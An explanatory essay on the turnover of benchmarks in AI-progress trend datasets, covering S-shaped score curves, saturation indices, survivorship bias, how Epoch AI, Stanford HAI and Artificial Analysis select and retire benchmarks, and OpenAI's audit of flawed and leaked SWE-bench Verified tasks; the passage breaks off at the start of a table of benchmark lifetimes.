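# Survivorship and turnover of benchmarks in datasets of AI progress

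## What is a trend dataset of AI benchmarks, and why does its membership matter?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks might be school mathematics problems, software faults, or questions about business documents. The score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. A single benchmark allows a comparison between the models tested on it, at about the time they were tested. Following AI progress over years requires a trend dataset, a collection of benchmark results over time. Most of the interest is in frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date.

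A trend dataset seldom follows the same benchmarks for long. The benchmarks it follows at a given moment are its tracked set, and turnover is the entry of new benchmarks and the exit of old ones. Turnover can be very fast. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a composite score called the Intelligence Index, and the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the changes. Version 4.0, from January 2026, had ten benchmarks. By version 5.0.1, in November, the firm had dropped some of them and replaced the rest with revised or harder versions.

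Changes like these move the headline number even when no model changes. VentureBeat reported that the top score on the index fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 came out. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis gave the leading model, Claude Opus 5, a score of 63. A reader comparing these three numbers would wrongly conclude that AI got much worse in January and had partly recovered by August. Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of model scores, avoids this error by leaving a model's entry blank if the model has no score on the current version, even if it has an older one.

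When benchmarks come and go one at a time and the line on the chart stays smooth, the effect of turnover is much harder to notice than a 23-point fall on the day of an announcement. This effect depends on how scores change as models improve.

### Why a benchmark informs only in its middle range

A benchmark's floor is the score of a model with none of the relevant ability. It is zero if the model must write its own answer, and 25% if it picks one of four options at random. The ceiling is the highest score any model could reach, which is below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, adjusts scores for both before comparing them, so that guessing counts as 0 and the best attainable result as 1. The adjustment can be large. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in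 its main tiers, which puts the ceiling at about 57%.

Between floor and ceiling, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Write C for a model's capability and D for a benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. Then

score = σ(C − D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Difficulty here has an exact meaning: it is the capability at which a model should score halfway between floor and ceiling.

| C − D | Score | Points gained per extra unit of capability, at that spot |
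|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 1.8 |
| −2 | 12% | 10.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 2 | 88% | 10.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.8 |

A model that climbs from −2 to 2 gains 76 points, while one that climbs from 4 to 8 gains less than two, which is within the noise of most tests. Epoch AI describes the same curve in three stretches. A model far below the benchmark's difficulty does no better than guessing, a model near it gains score roughly in proportion to capability, and a model far above it scores at or close to 100%. Benchmarks also differ in slope, which is how fast the score rises with capability. With a slope of 2, the formula becomes σ(2(C − D)), and the score rises from 12% to 88% over two units instead of four. So a steep benchmark covers a narrow range of capability, and models pass through it quickly.

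Benchmark scores are a poor way to compare models when they fall near the bottom or top of the scale. In data published by Epoch AI, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. Llama 3.1-8B, a small 2024 model that Epoch AI rates well below GPT-4 overall, scored 82% and 3%. The competition problems alone would rank the weaker model higher, but both models were at the floor, where a difference of a point or two means nothing. Two years after GPT-4, GPT-5 at its high setting scored 91% on the same competition problems, so that benchmark also had little room left to measure improvement.

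Ihle and Bynke (2026), in *A benchmark is a sensor*, treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument with a limited range. Each score gives an estimate of capability, with an error bar that widens towards both ends of the range. On the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite measure discussed below, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would place a model at 161.6 ± 0.75. A score of 95% would place it at 176 ± 4, an error bar about five times as wide. Ihle and Bynke warn against taking the exact figures seriously, because their toy model assumes the same amount of noise at every score, while real scores scatter less near the ends of the range.

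An ordinary benchmark of reasonable size cannot both separate models finely and stay useful for long, because its designer must trade precision for range. Ihle and Bynke observe that a benchmark with 1,000 questions of about equal difficulty separates models finely near that level and hardly at all elsewhere. If the questions instead run from easy to very hard, the benchmark covers a long range, but only a few questions bear on any one level, so its measurements are noisy.

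The S-shape is partly a convention borrowed from the theory of exams. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well, and that each would give different distances between models. The objection is sound, but it matters little here because, under any curve that flattens at a floor and a ceiling, scores that bunch up near 100% are no evidence that AI progress has slowed.

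A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation: the differences between the top models are within statistical error, and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. Matching human performance is not enough, because models may still differ measurably above that level. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so anyone charting AI progress over a decade cannot rely on one benchmark and has to keep finding new ones.

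### The main kinds of trend dataset

One familiar kind of chart compares AI scores with a human baseline. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) provided the template, a chart of well-known benchmarks with each benchmark's first score at −1 and human performance at 0. The paper opened with this chart to show why the field needed its new platform, where people write test items to fool current AI models. Each point on the chart is the model's score minus the human score, divided by the size of the gap between the first model and humans. If the first model got 60% and people get 90%, a later score of 75% is plotted at −0.5, and 93% at +0.1.

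The lines on the chart climbed to zero faster and faster. GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, was described on its release in 2018 as beyond the methods of the time, but it saturated within a year. Models had already passed the human score on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, when the chart appeared. Scientists and journals used the chart as a quick demonstration of accelerating progress.

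In 2023, on the blog of Contextual AI, a company that builds language-model products, Douwe Kiela and three co-authors called their own earlier plot "hopelessly outdated" and drew a new one with newer language-model benchmarks. Models had essentially reached human performance on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, but were still some way below it on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult reasoning tasks. The new lines were laid over the old ones, so the earlier benchmarks stayed visible. Similar charts are still in use. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has a section that compares benchmark results with human performance. These charts all set human performance at the same level for every benchmark, and their most noticeable feature is how steeply the lines rise towards it. How fast progress appears therefore depends on which benchmarks are included.

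Archives of leaderboard results are less selective. A leaderboard is a ranked table of scores on one benchmark, and an archive collects many of them, not necessarily combining them into a single trend. For years the main archive was Papers With Code, a public website with some 1,500 leaderboards, which shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera, though its data remain available. Niels, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, has since been rebuilding it with AI agents that read papers and extract the scores. Epoch AI keeps a smaller and more closely checked collection, focused on challenging and informative benchmarks. Turnover in an archive is easy to miss because an old table stays in place after new models stop appearing in it. Whatever an archive lacks is likely to be missing from other people's charts too, since they draw on its data. Kiela and his co-authors, for instance, found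 many of their 2023 numbers through Papers With Code.

Composite indices combine many benchmarks into one number per model. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter, and every benchmark has a fixed weight within its category. This average doesn't adjust for how hard the benchmarks are, so replacing easy ones with hard ones lowers it, as happened in January 2026. The ECI instead uses models that were tested on several benchmarks to place benchmarks and models on one scale, a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It currently draws on 59 benchmarks and still includes old ones such as GSM8K and SuperGLUE.

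### Survivorship bias, and two kinds of loss

Suppose someone measures how well investment funds did over the past twenty years by looking up the funds in a current database. Many funds closed in that time, mostly after poor results, and the database may no longer list them. If it doesn't, the average result of the remaining funds will be better than the average for all the funds an investor could have bought at the start. Judging a whole group by the members that remain in the records is an error called survivorship bias.

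Benchmarks raise the same problem, but they disappear for more varied reasons than funds, which disappear mainly through failure. Some benchmarks leave a tracked set because models have mastered them, and others because models made so little headway that people lost interest, and these two kinds of loss bias the set in opposite directions.

Removing a benchmark from a dataset can hide either progress or failure. Suppose the best model in one year scores 88%, 50% and 12% on three benchmarks, an average of 50%. The next year's best model scores 98% and 88% on the first two but still 12% on the third, which requires something it cannot do. The average of all three is now 66%. If the dataset's maintainers drop the first benchmark because it has been mastered, the average of the other two is 50%, the same as the year before, which hides the large gains. If they instead drop the third because people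 no longer run it, the average is 93%, which hides the failure. Recalculating the first year's average without the third benchmark doesn't help, because the average then rises from 69% to 93%, a gain of 24 points compared with 16 for the full set.

The gap a benchmark leaves in the record also depends on its last score. If a benchmark leaves at 98%, its later scores are easy to guess, since a stronger model would almost certainly be near the ceiling too. We can't make the same guess about a benchmark that left at 12%, because later models may have remained stuck or a new training method may have solved it within months. Akhtar and colleagues call such a benchmark stagnant rather than saturated, because the top models are statistically tied but well below the ceiling. They note that progress on stagnant benchmarks has resumed after changes in how models work, such as the introduction of models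 that reason at length before answering.

Statistics on the spread of scores do not always distinguish benchmarks that models have nearly solved from those they have barely begun to solve. Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the statistical error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks. They estimate the error cautiously, treating a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100. On such a test, the index is 0.70 if the first and fifth models score 95% and 93%, but 0.82 if they score 12% and 10%. The benchmark that models have barely begun to solve therefore looks more saturated than the one they have nearly solved. Akhtar and colleagues say that a high value at a low score does not mean that models have solved the task, but anyone who retired benchmarks by the index alone would remove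 both kinds.

Missing results are just as ambiguous. A benchmark is neglected when people stop running or reporting it before models have mastered it, and this can look exactly like retirement after success. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) compared Indian models with frontier models, but the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had published no scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Mastery is the likely reason for both, since several frontier models had already passed 90% on MMLU. But a developer may also leave out a result to save money or to make a model look better, and readers can't tell these reasons apart from the missing score alone.

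## How does a benchmark get into a trend dataset?

Most benchmarks never enter a trend dataset. Composite indices are especially selective; the Intelligence Index, for example, now includes only nine benchmarks. Benchmark authors, the model developers who decide whether to publish scores, and the compilers who maintain the datasets all narrow the selection. Although their motives differ, they all tend to prefer benchmarks that are hard but not impossible for current models.

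### Authors aim at tasks that models fail

People who write benchmarks want them to last, so the usual advice is to make them hard enough that models score low at first. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) recommend that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark launches, and they consider it obsolete if the best model already scores 80%. They draw on Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. Press goes further, suggesting questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

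Where a benchmark starts within the recommended range strongly affects how soon it can measure progress. On the S-curve described earlier, with a slope of 1, a model that scores 10% is 2.2 units below the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 0.1% is 6.9 units below. A benchmark that starts at 10% registers progress immediately, but if it starts at 0.1%, models must improve by 4.7 units to reach 10%, which is more than the 4.4 units that then take them from 10% to 90%. Until they reach 10%, the scores are mostly noise, since 0.1% of a 500-question test is half a question. Following Press's advice therefore gives a benchmark a long life but also a long initial period with little usable data. That may suit a benchmark's author, but it is little use to someone who needs a data point this year.

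*AI benchmarks should be like unit tests* (Konwinski, 2024) describes a milder version of the same idea. Unit tests are small automatic checks that programmers sometimes write before the code, so every check fails at first and the failures show what to work on. Konwinski's example of a good benchmark was SWE-bench, where the leading entry in May 2024 scored 12.5% and the runner-up 3.8%.

Authors can keep a benchmark's starting scores low by testing draft questions on existing models and discarding those the models get right. The best-known case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions on specialist academic subjects, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in early 2025. Contributors wrote questions with a single checkable answer that a web search would not find. The submission system tested each question on several leading models of the time, including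 GPT-4o and o1, and rejected it if they answered correctly, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Specialist reviewers suggested improvements to the remaining questions, and the organisers and other experts made the final selection. Of more than 70,000 attempts, only about 13,000 produced questions that reached human review. When the exam came out, the leading models scored below 10%.

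This kind of screening tends to keep questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that gives the right answer is counted as having failed. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) cites a review by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which found that 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had official answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. Experts make mistakes with or without screening, so the whole figure can't be attributed to the model check. But a check that removes mostly sound questions will raise the share of faulty ones among those that remain, and the human reviewers evidently did not catch them all.

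In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the researcher who blogs as shash42 also objects that a model fails some questions by bad luck, so scores on a screened benchmark can rise after launch faster than ability does. shash42 does not object to hard benchmarks as such, but wants benchmark authors to work out how the questions they keep differ from the ones they discard. Later gains will probably come from models improving at whatever sets the kept questions apart, which may have little to do with the ability in the benchmark's name.

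It has also become harder to make a benchmark on which models start with low scores. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, recalled on an Epoch AI podcast that it used to be "too easy" to make one on which models began at zero. His colleague Tom Adamczewski had been working on MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. MirrorCode gives a model a program's documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, and the model has to rebuild the program. Adamczewski expected this to be very hard, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. They had also rebuilt one program of about 16,000 lines that Adamczewski guesses would take an unaided engineer several weeks to rebuild.

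Burnham suggests first trying a few tasks from the hard end of the planned benchmark, and moving on to another project if models solve them. This applies the same screening as before to a whole project instead of a single question. Burnham thinks a benchmark that models have mastered by its release can still be worth publishing, because it measures progress that had been only an impression. But an author who wants the benchmark to track future models will still choose a different project.

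As benchmark authors look for harder tasks, they also change what their benchmarks test. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual format as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours. Models have now mastered so many benchmarks of this type that new ones have to drop at least one of these features. At a staff gathering, for example, the Epoch AI team laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. Top models scored around 40%. Other authors are turning to longer tasks, work that needs human judges, or mathematics that no human has solved. A trend dataset that adds these benchmarks moves from exam questions to other kinds of work, and the new benchmarks usually cost more to make and run.

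### Developers choose which scores to publish

A hard new benchmark adds nothing to a trend dataset until someone runs frontier models on it and publishes the results. Often the model's developer does this, in an announcement meant to impress customers. Baack and colleagues studied these announcements for 139 model releases in 2025 from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. They chose the developers based on their standing on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers, and their place in the Stanford AI Index's list of notable models.

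The announcements highlighted 231 different benchmarks, of which 71.9% had come out within the last three years and 28.1% in 2025 itself. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks in the collection dated from that year. Thirty-six of the 231 came wholly or partly from a developer that used them to test its own models.

Developers' choices overlapped little, and 63.2% of the benchmarks were highlighted by only one developer. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, was the most common choice but appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. The fifteenth most common appeared in 16%. A compiler who relied on announcements alone would have a mostly empty table, and the few well-filled columns would be for benchmarks that many developers had chosen to highlight.

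According to the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, the most used benchmarks are the most likely to attract further use. A developer with a new model wants to compare it with older ones, and the older models have scores only on benchmarks that other people have already run.

A benchmark's popularity also depends on how capable the models are. Baack and colleagues ranked benchmarks by a score that combines the number of developers and the number of releases, so that one prolific company could not determine the order. Among closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, the science test GPQA Diamond came first and the older MMLU only 35th. Among fully open-source models, MMLU came first and GPQA Diamond did not place. This is probably because most frontier models are closed and frontier models all score near the top of MMLU, while developers of weaker models can still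 use it to show what their models can do. The data include only ten fully open-source releases, so habit or the preferences of one or two developers could explain part of the difference.

Faults in a benchmark seem to matter less than one might hope, although the AI researcher Wei warns in *Successful language model evals* that people quickly dismiss a benchmark when they find that it marks a right answer wrong. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam in the announcements came after FutureHouse published its criticism of the benchmark in July 2025. Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism has little effect on popularity. Mentions of a benchmark released that January would normally grow during the year, so the criticism may have slowed its spread somewhat but did not stop it.

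These figures cover a single year, so they cannot show whether developers were dropping older benchmarks or the field was producing more new ones. They also count each benchmark once, however often developers used it. MMLU dates from 2020 and still ranked tenth overall, so new benchmarks may make up a smaller share of all mentions than the 71.9% suggests. Baack and colleagues excluded research papers and model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany many releases. Developers may have reported more benchmarks in those documents than in their announcements, which are short and written mainly for marketing.

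### Compilers apply rules of their own

Epoch AI, Stanford HAI and Artificial Analysis all explain at least part of how they choose benchmarks.

| | Epoch AI | Stanford HAI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | Diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used | Tasks that "can be structurally evaluated" | Realistic tasks that separate frontier models, with more private test sets |
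| Technical condition | A score between 0 and 1 | A human baseline, for the chart of AI against humans | A score that fits into a weighted average |
| Treatment of old benchmarks | Keeps them, and has added some on purpose | Keeps several on the chart | Removes them from the index |

Epoch AI (2024) launched its benchmarking hub on 27 November 2024 to track the "hardest and most informative" benchmarks. The hub began with two, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, the hardest questions from a collection of competition mathematics. Epoch AI says it chose them because they were convenient to run, models had not yet mastered them, and researchers were already using them a lot. It then added its mock version of AIME because models were nearing the maximum score on MATH Level 5, followed by FrontierMath and a checked version of SWE-bench. When choosing benchmarks that other people run, Epoch AI favours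 economically valuable tasks, rigorous testing, wide use, and tests that would be too expensive for it to run.

The Stanford AI Index has more continuity. According to Ruder's *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, the 2021 edition measured progress in language with SuperGLUE and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Both are still on the 2026 chart of AI against human performance, SQuAD as version 2.0. The chart also includes ImageNet, an even older test of image recognition, and harder benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond and OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Each line shows the best model's score that year as a percentage of the human score, so the chart can include benchmarks that are easy for current models, but not ones without a human score.

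Artificial Analysis follows the frontier most closely, and its version history gives a date for nearly every addition. It added AIME 2025 in August 2025 and Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of command-line tasks, that September. In June 2026 it moved to a newer edition of Terminal-Bench and a harder customer-service test, which it said "better separate frontier models". In September it added AA-Briefcase, which simulates weeks of office work, and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents. In October it replaced CritPt, a benchmark of physics research problems, with the 40 hardest of the 70 problems in CritPt's second version. Artificial Analysis thus selected the problems itself, which is normally the job of a benchmark's creators.

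New model releases also affect when benchmarks are added. Artificial Analysis had held back changes to keep its index stable during a run of major launches, then brought some forward in September because frontier models were improving so fast. The same update doubled the weight of private test sets to 40% to make it harder for developers to train towards the test. A benchmark with private questions therefore has a better chance of being added than an equally hard one with public questions.

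Some of the differences are purely technical. AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons and have no fixed maximum. Epoch AI leaves such benchmarks out of the ECI because the index's method needs scores between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Briefcase, which counts for 15% of its index. It subtracts 500 from each rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a model rated 1,500 gets 0.5.

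### What gets through

Benchmarks tend to get into a trend dataset when the best models have started to score on them but are still far from the maximum. Authors tend to drop or toughen benchmarks that are already easy for models, and developers and dataset compilers have little use for one that every model fails. When CritPt joined the Intelligence Index in January 2026, the best model scored 11.6% and several scored zero, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business*. When GDP.pdf was added, the best score was 33.2%.

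Scores can be further up a benchmark's range by the time it enters a dataset, because benchmarks take time to attract users. GPQA dates from late 2023 and joined Epoch AI's hub about a year later. By then Epoch AI had measured 55% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Corrected for guessing, that score is 40% of the way from floor to ceiling. These are only three cases, but they suggest reading "near the bottom" loosely, as the lower half of the range. Choosing benchmarks that are already widely used makes it harder to choose ones that are still difficult for models, because models have usually improved on a benchmark by the time everybody runs it.

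Compilers can add benchmarks they wrote themselves without waiting for them to become popular with developers. FrontierMath and MirrorCode entered the ECI this way, and AA-Briefcase entered the Intelligence Index. However, the ECI does not include *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems. Extreme difficulty may not be the only reason, since Epoch AI notes that such problems may not suit a simple accuracy score.

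The clearest exceptions are old benchmarks that a compiler adds to extend a series backwards. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 14 for which Epoch AI uses scores reported by developers, including WinoGrande and LAMBADA, two early tests of language understanding. Most of these have long been too easy for frontier models. Epoch AI added older benchmarks because a wider spread of difficulties makes its estimates more precise. The ECI normally starts with models from 2023, since earlier data are sparse. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* goes back to December 2021, but warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

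Adding benchmarks later does not undo the earlier selection. Epoch AI could use only scores that had been recorded, and for these 14 benchmarks they usually came from developers describing their own models. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may have picked flattering results. It tries to reduce this bias by running many tests itself and by taking scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results, flattering or not. That works well for models it can still run. But if developers in 2022 ignored a benchmark and nobody else tested their models on it, there may be no scores to recover, and the extended series will consist largely of the benchmarks that were popular at the time.

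## When and why do mastered or faulty benchmarks leave?

Compilers who deliberately remove a benchmark often cite saturation. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of how precisely models follow instructions, because it no longer separated frontier models well enough. It dropped GPQA Diamond in September, calling it "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated". Other benchmarks leave because someone finds errors or leaked answers, a harder version replaces them, or a whole compilation closes. Someone can explain each of these departures, which is seldom true when benchmarks fall out of use before models master them.

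### Measuring saturation

Whether a benchmark is saturated is partly a matter of judgement, and Akhtar and colleagues tried to turn the judgement into a calculation. Their index, introduced earlier, is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by its standard error, roughly the amount it would vary by chance. For a model that scores s on a test of n questions, they take the standard error to be

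SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / √n ),

and the standard error of the gap is √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² ). The textbook formula has n where this one has √n. They made the change because their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the textbook formula would make the largest tests look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores.

On MATH-500, for example, the leading model scored 99.2% and the fifth-ranked model scored 98.2%. The standard error of that one-point gap is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92, which is in the highest of five levels.

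| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Standard error of the gap (points) | Index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 0.99 | Very high |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.92 | Very high |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.77 | High |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 0.55 | Moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 0.22 | Low |

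The names of the levels are easy to misread. Two scores differ significantly at 95% confidence only if R is at least 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. Humanity's Last Exam is in the "low" level, but its R is 1.23, so its top models are statistically tied on these cautious error estimates. LiveBench has the highest index of the five, but Akhtar and colleagues consider it stagnant, not solved, because its best models score only about 79%.

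The levels also depend heavily on the settings. With the textbook error, MATH-500's index would be 0.14, which would move it from "very high" to "low". When Akhtar and colleagues tried that error on their whole sample, only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their level. When they compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth, 48.3% kept it. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations of about 0.9, so the index is better at ranking benchmarks by saturation than at deciding which ones are saturated.

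### What the index found in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 in the very high group. The "nearly half" figure is rough and would change with other settings.

Older benchmarks were slightly more saturated. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that also included popularity, answer format and several other properties, age and test size had the most consistent effects. Popularity added little once age was included.

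The way the sample was selected may partly explain why age matters so little. Akhtar and colleagues began with 61 technical reports and similar documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. These documents mentioned 190 benchmarks, of which they considered only those that appeared in at least five reports. They also searched highly cited papers, and later added benchmarks of types that were scarce in the sample, such as multilingual ones. Every benchmark also needed a reasonably current leaderboard. An old benchmark that everyone had stopped running would fail this last condition, whether or not models had mastered it. The 54.5% therefore describes old benchmarks that people still use, and the share among all old benchmarks could be higher or lower.

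Part of the effect of test size comes from how the index is calculated. If two benchmarks have identical top scores, the one with more questions has a smaller standard error, so its R is larger and its index lower. The regression would therefore show some effect of size even if size had no influence on how models' scores converge. Writing more questions is still good advice, because a larger test can detect smaller differences between models.

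Private test sets, whose questions or answers the benchmark's owners keep secret, did not visibly protect benchmarks from saturation. This evidence is weak because the sample had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, too few to rule out even a large benefit. The result is still plausible, because models can get better at a task even when secrecy keeps developers from training on the answers.

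Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues cited ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning puzzles, as an example that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. It is no longer a good example, given recent scores.

### How quickly scores have risen

Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 on ARC-AGI-2, the second benchmark in the series. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. By then, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, had launched ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts models in interactive environments. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

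By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. Whether ARC-AGI-3 is close to retirement depends on which setup a trend dataset uses, because the two models are almost nine points apart on the standard setup and can both still improve, while GPT-6.2 Astra already has the maximum score on the adapted one.

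Earlier benchmarks took longer to master. The best score on MATH, the source of MATH-500's problems, was 6.9% in the original 2021 paper. By 2025 the best score on MATH-500 was 99.2%, and Artificial Analysis removed it from the index that August. GPQA came out in November 2023 with a best score of 38.8%, from GPT-4, and models had reached 87.7% on GPQA Diamond by the time Akhtar and colleagues collected their data. In May 2026, Epoch AI considered GPQA "clearly saturated" but credited it with "remarkable staying power", although it was only two and a half years old.

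Artificial Analysis kept GPQA Diamond until September 2026, well after its top scores had begun to converge. The five best models in Akhtar and colleagues' data, all from 2025, scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, which gives an index of at least 0.8 by their formula. During such a delay, the mastered benchmark still counts toward the composite's average, but its scores barely rise as models improve, so the composite understates progress until the compiler removes the benchmark.

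In a wider count, *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models. It covered 52 benchmarks, mostly of reasoning in a broad sense, and counted a benchmark as solved once a model reached 80%. By that standard, models had solved 27. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. Only two were older, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, which both test video understanding.

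More than a quarter of the pre-2025 benchmarks in Deveci and Ataman's data were still unsolved, which does not support their conclusion that models had surpassed nearly all of them. Ten of the unsolved benchmarks came out before 2025, and there were only 27 solved benchmarks in total. Their conclusion does hold for benchmarks from before 2024.

An 80% threshold is also a crude test of whether a benchmark should be dropped. Some benchmarks still separate the leading models above 80%, while others, such as the first version of FrontierMath, have a highest achievable score below it.

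Developers' published scores also indicate how benchmarks leave. Deveci and Ataman observe that once a developer's models do well on a benchmark, the developer tends to report it less often for later models or stop reporting it. They do not count how many benchmarks each developer took up and then abandoned, so the 27 measures mastery rather than departures. They do show that mastery can end coverage of a whole subject. After 2023 the three developers took up no new benchmarks of common sense or reading comprehension, although researchers had continued to publish some. These were among the areas where models had solved most of the existing benchmarks. A trend dataset that relied on these developers' reports would gradually stop covering both abilities.

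### Errors and leaked answers

Benchmarks often stay in use despite known faults. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, all of which people were still using. These problems included wrong answers and test questions that had leaked into training data. SWE-bench Verified is unusual because a major developer publicly gave it up and explained why.

OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified to fix the original SWE-bench, which contained some unclear or impossible tasks. It had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the result in August 2024 as a more reliable test, and it became one of the standard scores in announcements of new models. Eighteen months after the benchmark's release, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding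 capabilities* (2026) advised other developers to stop reporting it.

Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the slowdown, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that required a particular implementation. In one task, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that were not in the description.

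About 82 of the 138 audited tasks were faulty, which is 16% of all 500. If none of the 82 can be solved from its description and the other tasks are sound, an honest solver can score at most roughly 84%. The best score, 80.9%, was only about three points below this estimated ceiling, though 19 points below 100%. Sorting retired benchmarks into mastered and unmastered by their last raw score could easily put this one in the wrong group.

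Models can also exceed such a ceiling by reproducing memorized answers, since the tasks come from public code that developers use for training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible, enough to add six points to its score. In one case, the model's written reasoning included details from a later version of the software, among them an option that the hidden tests required but the task did not mention.

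To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had the correct answers and might have given them away in its questions, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for this. The test shows that some answers had leaked, but it does not measure how much the leaks raised each model's score.

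OpenAI also had a commercial reason to abandon SWE-bench Verified. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was ahead of GPT-5.2 on it. But OpenAI supported its case against the benchmark with published examples that anyone can check, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". Epoch AI still lists the benchmark and uses 484 of its 500 tasks.

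As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro. Its check found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model could recite a complete repair.

### Harder versions and short lives

A compiler can also replace a benchmark before it is fully saturated. The version history of the Intelligence Index lets us calculate how long individual benchmarks lasted. The table shows nine that joined and left between August 2025 and October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis.

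| Benchmark | Joined | Left | Months | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Aug 2025 | Jan 2026 | 5 | Removed |
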